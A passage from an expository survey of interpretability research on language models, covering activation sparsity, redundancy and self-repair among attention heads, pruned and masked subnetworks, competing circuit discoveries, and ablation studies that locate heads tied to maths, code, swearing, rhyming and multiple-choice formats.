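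Instead of choosing a threshold, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measure how many values they can set to zero before performance suffers. They keep the largest values by absolute size until these make up at least a share p of the vector's total absolute size, and zero the rest. For example, the absolute sizes of 8, −4, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 16, so a share of 85 percent is 13.6. The first three have a combined absolute size of 14, so the other three become zero, for a sparsity of 50 percent. The "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity that preserves 99 percent of the intact model's performance.

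They measured it in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and found that it generally increased with model size, as it does with ReLU, but varied considerably between tasks. The models tolerated the most zeros in the neurons' final values, after the two factors have been multiplied. But they tolerated about as many in the vector that enters the feedforward layer as in the gate, except perhaps in the largest models, even though no nonlinear function has switched off that vector's entries. So in current models, activation sparsity seems to depend largely on how much error the later layers can absorb, and less on whether neurons are on or off. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice, which has consistently been the most forgiving format.

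### How many earlier neurons a neuron depends on

A model could have sparse connections between its neurons even if most of them were active. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, looked for such connections in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split a neuron's input into a separate contribution from each earlier neuron and each channel of attention output. They score the influence of component s on a neuron as

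R = ⟨w, u_s⟩² · Var(c_s)

where w is the neuron's vector of input weights, u_s is the vector that component s writes, and c_s is that component's activation after the rescaling step that precedes the feedforward layer. A component with a dot product of 2 whose activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.04. One with a dot product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.25, so it matters more despite the weaker connection.

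This score resembles Wanda's, but it uses a signal's variance instead of its overall size. The huge constant entry that a super weight creates would therefore score high with Wanda and close to zero here. This suits Knittel and Pfister's next test, which keeps a neuron's highest-scoring inputs and sets the others to their averages, because replacing a constant with its average doesn't change it.

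Small subsets of inputs closely preserved most neurons' activations. Most dot products were near zero, and neurons tended to depend more on nearby layers than on distant ones. Knittel and Pfister then restricted every neuron in every layer to a subset of its inputs at the same time, so errors could build up through the network. Perplexity stayed close to the intact model's as long as the restriction was moderate. This is better evidence than a count of silent neurons because it concerns what a neuron responds to.

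Even when each neuron has only a few inputs, a behaviour that passes through many layers may draw on a large part of the model. If a neuron depends on 20 earlier ones, each of those on 20 more, and so on, there could be as many as 8,000 neurons three steps back. Tracing a single connection is still much easier when most of the others are negligible.

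## Redundancy: why removable does not mean unused

The second premise is that removable parts contribute little in the intact model. This can fail with just two attention heads. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the logit of the correct answer, nothing else affects that logit, and the only other answer has a logit of 1. The correct answer ranks first whenever A and B together add more than 1.

| Heads present | Logit of the correct answer | Its probability | Top answer |
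|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 95% | correct |
| Only A, or only B | 2 | 73% | correct |
| Neither | 0 | 27% | wrong |

Suppose removing either of two attention heads leaves a model's answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong. Someone who removed the heads one at a time and counted correct answers would conclude that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly.

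Pruning would keep one of the heads, and chance would determine which, because importance scores come from a limited sample of text. A may score slightly lower than B on one sample and slightly higher on another. Removing the lower-scoring head makes the other essential. If the loss is −log of the correct answer's probability, each head has a gradient score of 0.09 while both are present. Removing A raises B's score to 0.54, although B itself has not changed.

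In the intact model, A contributes half of the behaviour, and deleting B would not remove the behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the pruned model would wrongly report that the behaviour is located in B.

In this example, removing one head lowers the probability from 95 to 73 percent, which reveals redundancy that accuracy misses. Real models can be harder to interpret because later components often compensate for a removal by restoring part of the lost logit.

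### Later components that compensate

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across this in GPT-2 small. They studied the Mary and John task mentioned earlier, in which the right answer is the name that occurs only once, and identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that the other name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name movers" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers disabled the name movers, several other heads began to copy the name. They called these backup name movers, because they don't normally copy the name in such sentences.

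The twelve feedforward layers behaved like heads A and B. Disabling any one of them except the first left the model good at the task, but disabling all eleven later layers made it unable to do the task at all. Testing only single removals would make those eleven look dispensable.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a replacement can also disrupt later layers.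 When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 in one example, those of layer 20 added much more to the answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the middle of the model, such responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Sometimes a later attention layer compensated for the missing one. In other cases, late feedforward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. McGrath and colleagues call this a reduction in erasure. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers, for a head that adds 2 to the logit and later components that make up 70 percent of that amount when the head is removed.

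| Arrangement | Head's contribution | Later component before removal | Later component after removal | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Backup | +2 | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Erasure | +2 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

An ablation experiment can't distinguish the last two rows, but they have opposite implications for the second premise. With a backup, the head performed the whole function in the intact model and removing it still had little effect, so the premise is false. With erasure, the later component was already cancelling most of what the head added, so the head's net contribution was small. McGrath and colleagues found that the balance between the two shifts with depth. When they ablated attention at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from feedforward layers. The premise may therefore be closer to the truth for late attention layers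 than for middle ones.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families, and called the compensation self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own effect, so the model did better without the head.

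Some of this repair involves no other component taking over. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so the rescaling before the unembedding enlarges everything that is left. If S is the vector's size before the removal and S′ its size afterwards, and later components don't change,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, rather than the −0.5 expected without rescaling. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30 percent of self-repair to this step, though they treat the number as a rough indication. How often the vector shrinks also depends on the method of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the vector shrank 91 percent of the time when they replaced the head's output with values from other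 text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros. Pruning in effect uses zeros, so a good deal of this effect will be present in pruning studies.

It isn't obvious why a model would have backups for parts that never fail in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that many heads respond to a cue that a task still needs doing. The first head to respond does the task and removes the cue. If that head is missing, the cue remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they note that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is disabled, and that they begin copying on the Mary and John sentences if they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. A head that looks idle on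 one task may therefore be regularly used on other text. This explanation doesn't cover every head. Induction heads, for example, don't seem to have replacements.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda think much of circuit analysis therefore remains valid. A few components matter so much more than the rest that their effects stand out even after other components compensate for their removal. This is less reassuring for pruning, which targets the components whose removal has the smallest effect. A head with a substantial role and a good backup can easily be among them.

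### Good, random and bad subnetworks of BERT

Self-repair happens immediately, without any change to the weights. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) instead tested how well the discarded parts of a model could perform a task after being trained on it. They trained BERT on nine language-understanding tasks, five times each, with different random starting values for the new output layer. In every run, they removed the heads and feedforward layers with the lowest gradient scores for as long as the model kept 90 percent of its original task performance. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork.

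They compared it with two others of the same size. One was a random selection of heads and layers. The other, the "bad" subnetwork, consisted of the discarded parts plus enough randomly chosen others to match. They tested each subnetwork as it was, then reset it to BERT's pre-trained weights, retrained it on the task and tested it again. They repeated the comparison with single weights, chosen by magnitude. The table shows four of the tasks, and each cell lists the scores in the order good / random / bad.

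| Task | Full BERT | Heads and layers, before retraining | Heads and layers, after retraining | Single weights, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 84 | 76 / 64 / 60 | 80 / 79 / 80 | 84 / 76 / 62 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 92 | 83 / 69 / 63 | 89 / 84 / 77 | 91 / 81 / 61 |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 93 | 84 / 69 / 62 | 87 / 89 / 86 | 92 / 83 / 82 |
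| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 56 | 51 / 43 / 34 | 50 / 42 / 41 | 54 / 16 / 2 |

Before retraining, the good heads and layers performed clearly better than the others, so the scores had identified parts that the trained model relied on more. After retraining, random subnetworks mostly matched the good ones, and on some tasks even the bad ones did.

The bad subnetworks were not as bad as their name suggests, partly because they overlapped with the good ones, most of which contained more than half of the model. If a good subnetwork has 60 percent of the parts, a bad one of the same size has to take the other 40 percent plus 20 percent from the good one, so they share a third of their parts. Retraining can also teach a head something it never did before. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained randomly chosen heads and layers of a BERT with random weights. These averaged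 52 over the nine tasks, compared with 67 for the bad subnetworks and 42 for always giving the most common answer. The discarded parts therefore held something useful from pre-training, though this doesn't show what they had been doing before retraining.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on the second premise, Prasanna and colleagues kept only the heads and feedforward layers that had survived in all five runs. For most tasks these "super-survivors" held about 10 to 26 percent of the weights, and after retraining they lost only about 10 points on average. Without retraining, they scored 34 on MNLI, no better than guessing, and 54 on SST-2. Every removed part had been dispensable in at least one run, but removing all of them together destroyed the ability, as happens with heads A and B.

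Nor did surviving every run make these parts uniquely suited to the tasks. After retraining, random and bad sets of the same small size did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. (On CoLA the super-survivors were far ahead, with 49 against 15 and 13.)

The good subnetworks also varied from run to run. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and found values from 0.15 to 0.32. If half the heads survive each run, two runs would agree on half of the heads by chance, and on about 58 to 66 percent at these kappa values. At any stage of pruning, most heads had similarly low scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well.

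However, this instability could have another cause. Each run trained BERT again, so the five models may rely on different heads. Establishing redundancy within a single model would require keeping the model fixed and varying only the pruning.

Even for one model and one task, the set of removable heads also depends on what else is pruned. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, the model needed 22 percent of them, but when they also pruned feedforward layers, it needed 49 percent.

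When individual weights were pruned, the good subnetworks did perform better than the others, as they had in the lottery ticket experiments on BERT. Pruning heads probably gave a different result because a random selection of heads still contains complete, pre-trained heads, whereas deleting half the weights at random damages every head. This complicates the localization argument. Although the choice of individual weights matters a great deal, researchers hope to attribute behaviours to heads and layers, which are largely interchangeable once retraining is allowed.

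### Why searching for a subnetwork is a form of training

Some methods search directly for a subnetwork that does the task instead of ranking the parts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes one called subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing keeps the weights fixed and puts a gate on each one, much like those Voita and colleagues put on heads. It then adjusts the gates to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on open gates.

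Such a search can do more than uncover what is already there. It leaves the weights' values unchanged, but it is still a form of training because it adjusts one number per weight until the network does well on the task.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed how powerful this is in image classifiers. They gave a network random weights and never changed them. Each weight w, leading from neuron u to neuron v, also had a score s, and the network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Training adjusted the scores by the rule

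s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

where Z_u is the output of u, I_v is the total input to v, L is the loss and α is the step size. The score rises when the weight's contribution, Z_u · w, would move v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. Weights that are currently switched off get updates too, so they can return.

In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, the search found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that correctly classified 73.3 percent of the photos in the ImageNet test. This matches the score of a trained ResNet-34, which is smaller than Wide ResNet-50 and has 21.8 million weights. A random network with all its weights switched on produces random outputs, so the intact network's behaviour did not show the subnetwork's ability.

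The explanation is the number of subnetworks. A hundred weights have about 10³⁰ subsets, so even if only one in 10²⁰ were useful, there would be about ten billion useful subsets. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept 30 to 70 percent of the weights, where there are the most possible combinations.

This also works for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying a different mask for each layer to the same random weights. It scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU on two standard tests. With word embeddings from a trained model, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, which is 98 and 92 percent of a trained transformer's scores.

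A successful mask is thus weak evidence that the intact model does the task with the selected weights. The problem is worst for masks over single weights. Choosing which of BERT's 110 million weights to keep leaves far more room to build something new than choosing which of its 144 heads to keep. Many circuit searches fall in between, because they select connections between components, and a small model has tens of thousands of these.

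### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for more than one circuit that does the Mary and John task. They selected among roughly 32,500 edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on every edge it used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

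Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms coexist and are active in the intact model, but some of their results fit this poorly. When they cut only the first subnetwork's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90 percent of the second subnetwork remained. The model therefore can't use the second subnetwork as a backup for the first. The second subnetwork may need the edges it shares with the first, or it may work only when everything else is inactive.

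The twenty subnetworks found by repeating the search had 11 edges in common, out of the 7,382 they used between them. Each run selected about 3 percent of the edges, so chance alone would leave no edge common to all twenty. The 11 shared edges achieved more than 90 percent accuracy by themselves.

Within that core, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a path of three edges that reached 86.7 percent accuracy alone. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31 percent. This is a real case of the pattern in the two-head example, though not an exact match, because the edges lie on a single path and cutting one should already interrupt it.

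The path also runs, surprisingly, through the eighth head of GPT-2's eleventh layer, which Wang and colleagues had classified as a "negative name mover" because it lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. It can probably produce the right answer in isolation because the path supplies only the head's values. With nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head should attend to all tokens about equally and lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. The wrong name occurs twice, so its logit should fall more than the right name's. If this explanation is correct, the search found a method that works but differs from the one the intact model uses.

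Arbitrary details of a search can change its result too. One common method, ACDC, tests edges one after another and deletes those that make little difference. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, it returned circuits of about 353 edges that had 174 in common. Some of the variation also arises because the usual test is easy to pass. In their experiments with another method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent when the subnetwork only had to choose the right name, but by 34 percent when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

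Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret such variety differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using rare tokens for some circuits and common ones for others. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did repeated extractions for the same frequency range, and edges found only in the circuits for one range also helped with tokens from the others. In the four larger models, the edges common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. This evidence suggests that the circuits shared a stable core and varied in their extra edges, rather than being separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

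Individual neurons can also substitute for one another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question that asks only for the first step, such as who the main character is. This usually changed the top answer to the first-step answer ("Simba" instead of "Scar"), whereas overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

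Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. If each of 12 neurons moves the logit difference by 0.5, five of them can overturn a lead of 2.4, and the group contains two separate sets of five. Overturning a lead of 3.6 takes eight neurons, and the group is too small to contain two separate sets of eight. The effects of the neurons in Yavuz's groups did roughly add up, so the separate subsets are probably parts of one combined effect rather than alternative mechanisms.

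A model can also use several mechanisms for one task without any of them being redundant. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, which differ, for example, in how many people a sentence mentions. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In such cases the model may need both circuits, each for its own inputs.

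### Controls that answer these objections

Joint ablation is the most direct way to find redundant parts, but it reveals heads A and B only if someone thinks to remove them together. OPT-66B's 4,608 heads form 10.6 million pairs, and testing every pair would still miss any job that three heads share. Yavuz could test every combination because each group had only 12 neurons. In larger searches, a practical compromise is to remove the most important heads first, then measure the rest again to see which have become more important.

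Testing both sufficiency and necessity catches a different error, that of omitting heads the model uses. In the two-head example, B alone is sufficient for the right answer but not necessary, while A and B together are sufficient and necessary. Wang and colleagues therefore required their circuit to do the task by itself and to be complete, meaning that it should contain every head the model uses for the task. A circuit containing only B would be incomplete. Removing B from both the circuit and the full model would show this, because only the circuit would stop working. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well on easier tests of this kind but failed the hardest ones.

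*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) separately tests the effects of isolating and removing small subnetworks that predict the next token from the current one alone. The subnetworks make these predictions in isolation, and removing them severely damages the full model's predictions of ordinary text. The paper adds a stricter ideal, that removing a circuit should eliminate only the behaviour in question, but such broad damage can't show that the subnetworks meet it.

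A large effect can also mislead if the replacement value is unnatural. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal hurt the model's answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so the group passed the usual control. But overwriting them with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied between questions, so they can't have carried much information about any particular capital.

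For subnetworks found by a mask search, the natural control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds an equally small subnetwork that does the task equally well, the original result is little evidence about the trained model. Prasanna and colleagues' random BERT was a similar control for retraining. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for the opposite error, that their method would miss separate mechanisms that did exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and verified that their method could tell the two apart. Without that check, they might have failed to find separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens only because the method was too weak.

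Repeating a search from different random starting points shows how much of the result is arbitrary. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select, which isolates a stable core but can discard redundant parts that the model uses. If heads A and B can each supply the answer, and half the runs keep A while the other half keep B, neither appears in most runs and the resulting circuit contains no head that supplies the answer. A better sign of redundancy would be that every run keeps A or B but hardly any keeps both.

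## Whether the parts that matter are specific to one behaviour

The third premise requires parts whose removal damages one ability and spares the others. Super weights don't meet this requirement because removing them damages every ability. In OPT-66B, the most important attention heads for two different tasks overlapped far more than chance would predict.

Finding that removing some heads damages one ability and spares another is not quite enough to show that those heads are specific to the damaged ability, because some tasks break more easily than others. Suppose that removing any head made the model slightly noisier. A maths problem with a ten-step solution would suffer more than a multiple-choice question, so almost any head could look like a "maths head". The evidence is more convincing if removing one set of heads damages maths but not rhyming, and removing another set damages rhyming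 but not maths, because general noisiness can't explain both results.

### Finding a few heads among a thousand

Bair and colleagues looked for task-specific heads in six models from the Llama and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one takes 1,024 evaluations. Picking five heads one at a time, and testing all the others again after each pick, takes about 5,120. Their method needs only 100 or 200:

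1. Set the outputs of a random set of heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on a small sample of the task, such as 100 maths problems.
2. Repeat this with other random sets, balanced so that every head is off about equally often.
3. Estimate each head's effect from all the scores together.
4. Remove the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and test the model on the full benchmarks.

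For the third step, they write the scores as

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y lists the M measured accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, and Φ is a table with one row per evaluation and one column per head, containing a 1 wherever a head was off. The unknown x_j is the change in accuracy from removing head j, and ε is everything the sum leaves out. With 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, infinitely many values of x fit perfectly. Bair and colleagues choose among them with a method called the Lasso, which minimizes

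(1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of x, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

This relies on the two earlier assumptions, that few heads matter for a task (sparsity) and that their effects roughly add up (additivity). Under these assumptions, compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing signals from few measurements, needs on the order of k·log(N/k) evaluations to find k important heads among N. For 5 heads among 1,024, that is 5 × ln(204.8), or about 27. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the actual number may differ, but it grows slowly with the number of heads. Doubling the number of heads adds only 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5, before applying that factor.

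The settings for maths in Llama-3.1-8B show why so few evaluations can be enough. Each of the 100 evaluations turned off about 20 heads, so each head was off about twice. If turning off one particular head lowers the score by 30 points, about two evaluations will have very low scores. Two random sets of 20 heads that both include this head share, on average, only about 0.35 other heads. Nearly all the other heads turned off in those two evaluations were also off in another evaluation with a normal score, which rules them out.

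The Lasso returns a short list even when the true effects are spread over hundreds of heads, so the evidence for sparsity comes from the fourth step, not from the short list. The method is also likely to miss heads that can compensate for each other. With 2 percent of heads off at a time, a given pair is off together in about one evaluation in 2,500, so a set of 100 evaluations will usually not include one with both off.

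The additivity assumption seems adequate for this purpose. Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which also estimates interactions between heads. With 500 evaluations, ProxySPEX found five heads whose removal lowered the maths score by 41.9 points. With 300 evaluations, their method found five whose removal lowered it by 41.1 points, even though it searched the whole model and ProxySPEX searched only three layers.

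### What removing five heads does

The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after removing the five heads found for each task. The number in brackets is the average change on four general tests: HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU. The maths test is GSM8K, and the code test is MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words in the answers to 12 prompts that ask for swearing, relative to the intact model.

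| Model | Heads | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | −40.6 (−1.0) | −11.7 (−0.7) | −80.0 (−0.5) | −18.3 (−2.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | −40.8 (−1.3) | −10.4 (−1.0) | −36.0 (−1.2) | −20.1 (−0.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | −22.8 (−1.0) | −6.9 (−1.2) | −73.0 (−1.5) | −32.7 (−0.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | −23.3 (−0.2) | −36.0 (−2.2) | −32.6 (−1.4) | −30.1 (−2.6) |
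| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | −60.5 (−1.0) | −34.9 (−3.7) | −61.2 (−0.3) | −27.7 (−3.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | −31.7 (−0.7) | −49.0 (−1.8) | −21.8 (−0.1) | −17.4 (−0.6) |

These are large effects for so few heads. By comparison, removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by about 6 points and its code score by about 1. Some results are noisy; the swearing score for Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, varied by 30 points between runs. A model that refuses to answer or replaces letters with asterisks would get the same low swearing score as one that can no longer produce swear words.

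It is harder to judge how specific the effects are, because all four general tests are multiple-choice, while the target tasks require the model to write something. Throughout the pruning studies, scores have dropped least on multiple-choice tests, so the difference in results could partly reflect the format. For maths, at least, the format can't be the full explanation. Bair and colleagues also tested the heads they had found with GSM8K on simple arithmetic questions, scored by comparing the likelihoods of given answers. Llama-3.1-8B's score on these fell by 60 points, while its scores on the general tests, which are scored in much the same way, barely changed.

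The tables for each model report how each set of heads affects its own task and the general tests, but not the other three abilities, so they don't show whether heads found for one ability also matter for the others. The lists of heads give indirect evidence. Bair and colleagues ran four search methods on each task for Llama-3.1-8B. Two heads appeared on all four lists for maths, and one head did so for each of code, swearing and rhyming. These five heads are all different. The rest of each list varied by method, and one head appeared on both a maths list and a rhyming list. Each task therefore seems to depend heavily on one or two heads of its own, and the other heads listed seem to be largely noise. Bair and colleagues say much the same about maths, where two heads account for a loss of 35 points.

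According to Bair and colleagues, an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues had already described those two heads. In a sum such as 12 + 30, one tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second. They seem to fetch the numbers, and other parts of the model presumably do the adding. Without the numbers, the answer will be wrong wherever the addition happens, so the method may have localized the fetching rather than the addition.

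This fits the study's finding that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the model did the task quite poorly. They therefore don't regard the heads as a self-contained circuit.

The largest drop on a standard benchmark, 60.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, is one of the less clear cases. Four of the model's five maths heads are in the first two layers, where nearly all later computation depends on their output, and one of these four is also listed for rhyming. But scores on the general tests fell by only one point, so these heads can't be indispensable for everything.

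### Does localization increase with size?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly, perhaps because they have enough heads for some to specialize. The drops in the table don't show a consistent trend with size. In the Qwen family, the middle model lost most in maths and the smallest lost most in code. Larger models also often start from higher scores, so they can lose more points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 78.5 percent on GSM8K and lost about half of its score, while the 1B version started at 32.9 percent and lost more than two thirds. The drops are also hard to compare because five heads are 1 percent of the heads in the smaller model and only half a percent of those in the larger one.

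Transfer between tests is better evidence that model size matters. In the 8B and 3B Llama models, removing the GSM8K heads also lowered the arithmetic score by 60 and 54 points, and the two tests' lists of five heads had two heads in common. In the 1B model, the lists had no heads in common, and removing the GSM8K heads lowered the arithmetic score by only 2 points. Removing the code heads lowered the 8B model's score on a second programming test by about 16 points, but the smaller models' scores by 4 points or less. So the smaller models' heads may be specific to a test rather than to an ability, though three models from one family are too few to settle this.

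### Universal heads and heads for a test format

The search also found some heads that matter for several tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the results above. Those results are therefore specific partly because of this selection, though excluding the universal heads doesn't guarantee that disabling the remaining ones would leave performance on the general tests intact.

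Universal heads are in the first or second layer. The table shows the effect of removing a single one, again in percentage points. (L1H29 is head 29 of layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.)

| Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
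| Qwen-2.5-14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Without head L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On one programming test it answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime, and on the other it printed rows of backticks. This head does something more basic than maths or programming. Its counterpart L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, so its output may be close to a constant. If so, the harm caused by zeroing it would be misleading.

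The table also shows that the difference between "universal" and "task-specific" heads is one of degree. Removing L1H29 left swearing and rhyming intact. Removing Qwen-2.5-14B's universal head lowered scores on the general tests by 1.9 points, slightly less than removing that model's five code heads did. The head counts as universal because both maths and code depend on it.

Bair and colleagues found another kind of head when they looked for hazardous knowledge. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone do harm. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.5 to 23.4 percent, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on chemistry, computer security and all of MMLU also fell to about chance, so the head seems to handle the multiple-choice format rather than knowledge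 of the subject. The score on a few maths problems hardly changed, so someone who checked only those and the biology questions might mistakenly report having found the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head. Bair and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B, and no method lowered its WMDP scores by much.

Removing a dangerous ability by deleting the heads it seems to depend on runs into a serious problem if those heads only handle the test's format. A model that has lost such a head fails a biology test but may still explain the same biology in prose. To show that a part is specific to an ability, an experimenter has to test the ability in several formats and test other abilities in the same format.

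### Pruning for one task and testing another

Another way to test the premise is to prune a model with text from one task and see which abilities survive. Wanda's scores depend on a sample of text, so if different tasks depend on different weights, the choice of sample should affect which abilities the pruned model keeps.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, first estimated how much each weight of Llama-2-7B matters for a given text s. Their score is

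A(s, w) = | w · ∂D(s, w)/∂w |

where D is the logit of the most likely next token. This is Michel and colleagues' importance score for heads, applied to single weights. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the scores for different texts, which is 1 if the same weights matter in the same proportions and near 0 if the important weights are mostly different. In the early layers, the scores were fairly similar whatever the task. In layers 20 to 30, two questions from MMLU had an average similarity of 0.70 and two programming problems 0.72, but an MMLU question and a programming problem only 0.18.

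So deeper weights seem more specific to a task, though the format may again be part of the reason. MMLU questions were much more similar to HellaSwag (0.63), where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, than to GSM8K's maths problems (0.23), even though MMLU includes maths.

The pruning experiment gave much weaker results. Wang and colleagues deleted half the weights of three models without retraining, using either MMLU or SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, as the sample.

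| Model | MMLU score: intact / pruned with MMLU / pruned with SIQA | SIQA score: intact / pruned with MMLU / pruned with SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2 / 35.2 / 34.8 | 54.3 / 42.2 / 41.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.1 / 44.9 / 40.2 | 62.5 / 54.3 / 55.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.0 / 34.8 / 29.3 | 68.4 / 56.6 / 56.6 |

Pruning with MMLU text preserved MMLU scores better in all three models, by about 5 points in two of them. Pruning with SIQA text helped on SIQA in only one model, by less than a point. The scores in this table are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test had 256 questions and that a difference of 0.4 points is a single question. MMLU is the more varied sample, and pruning with it gave lower perplexity on ordinary text in every model, so its advantage may not be specific to exam questions. The direction of the results mostly fits the third premise, but the choice of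 sample mattered much less than the pruning itself. At 50 percent sparsity, pruning for one task apparently keeps most of the weights that the other needs.

### Where training changes a model

One can also ask which weights change when a model learns something new. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained models on individual language tasks and then copied a small part of the change back into the original model:

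θ_graft = θ_before + m ⊙ (θ_after − θ_before)

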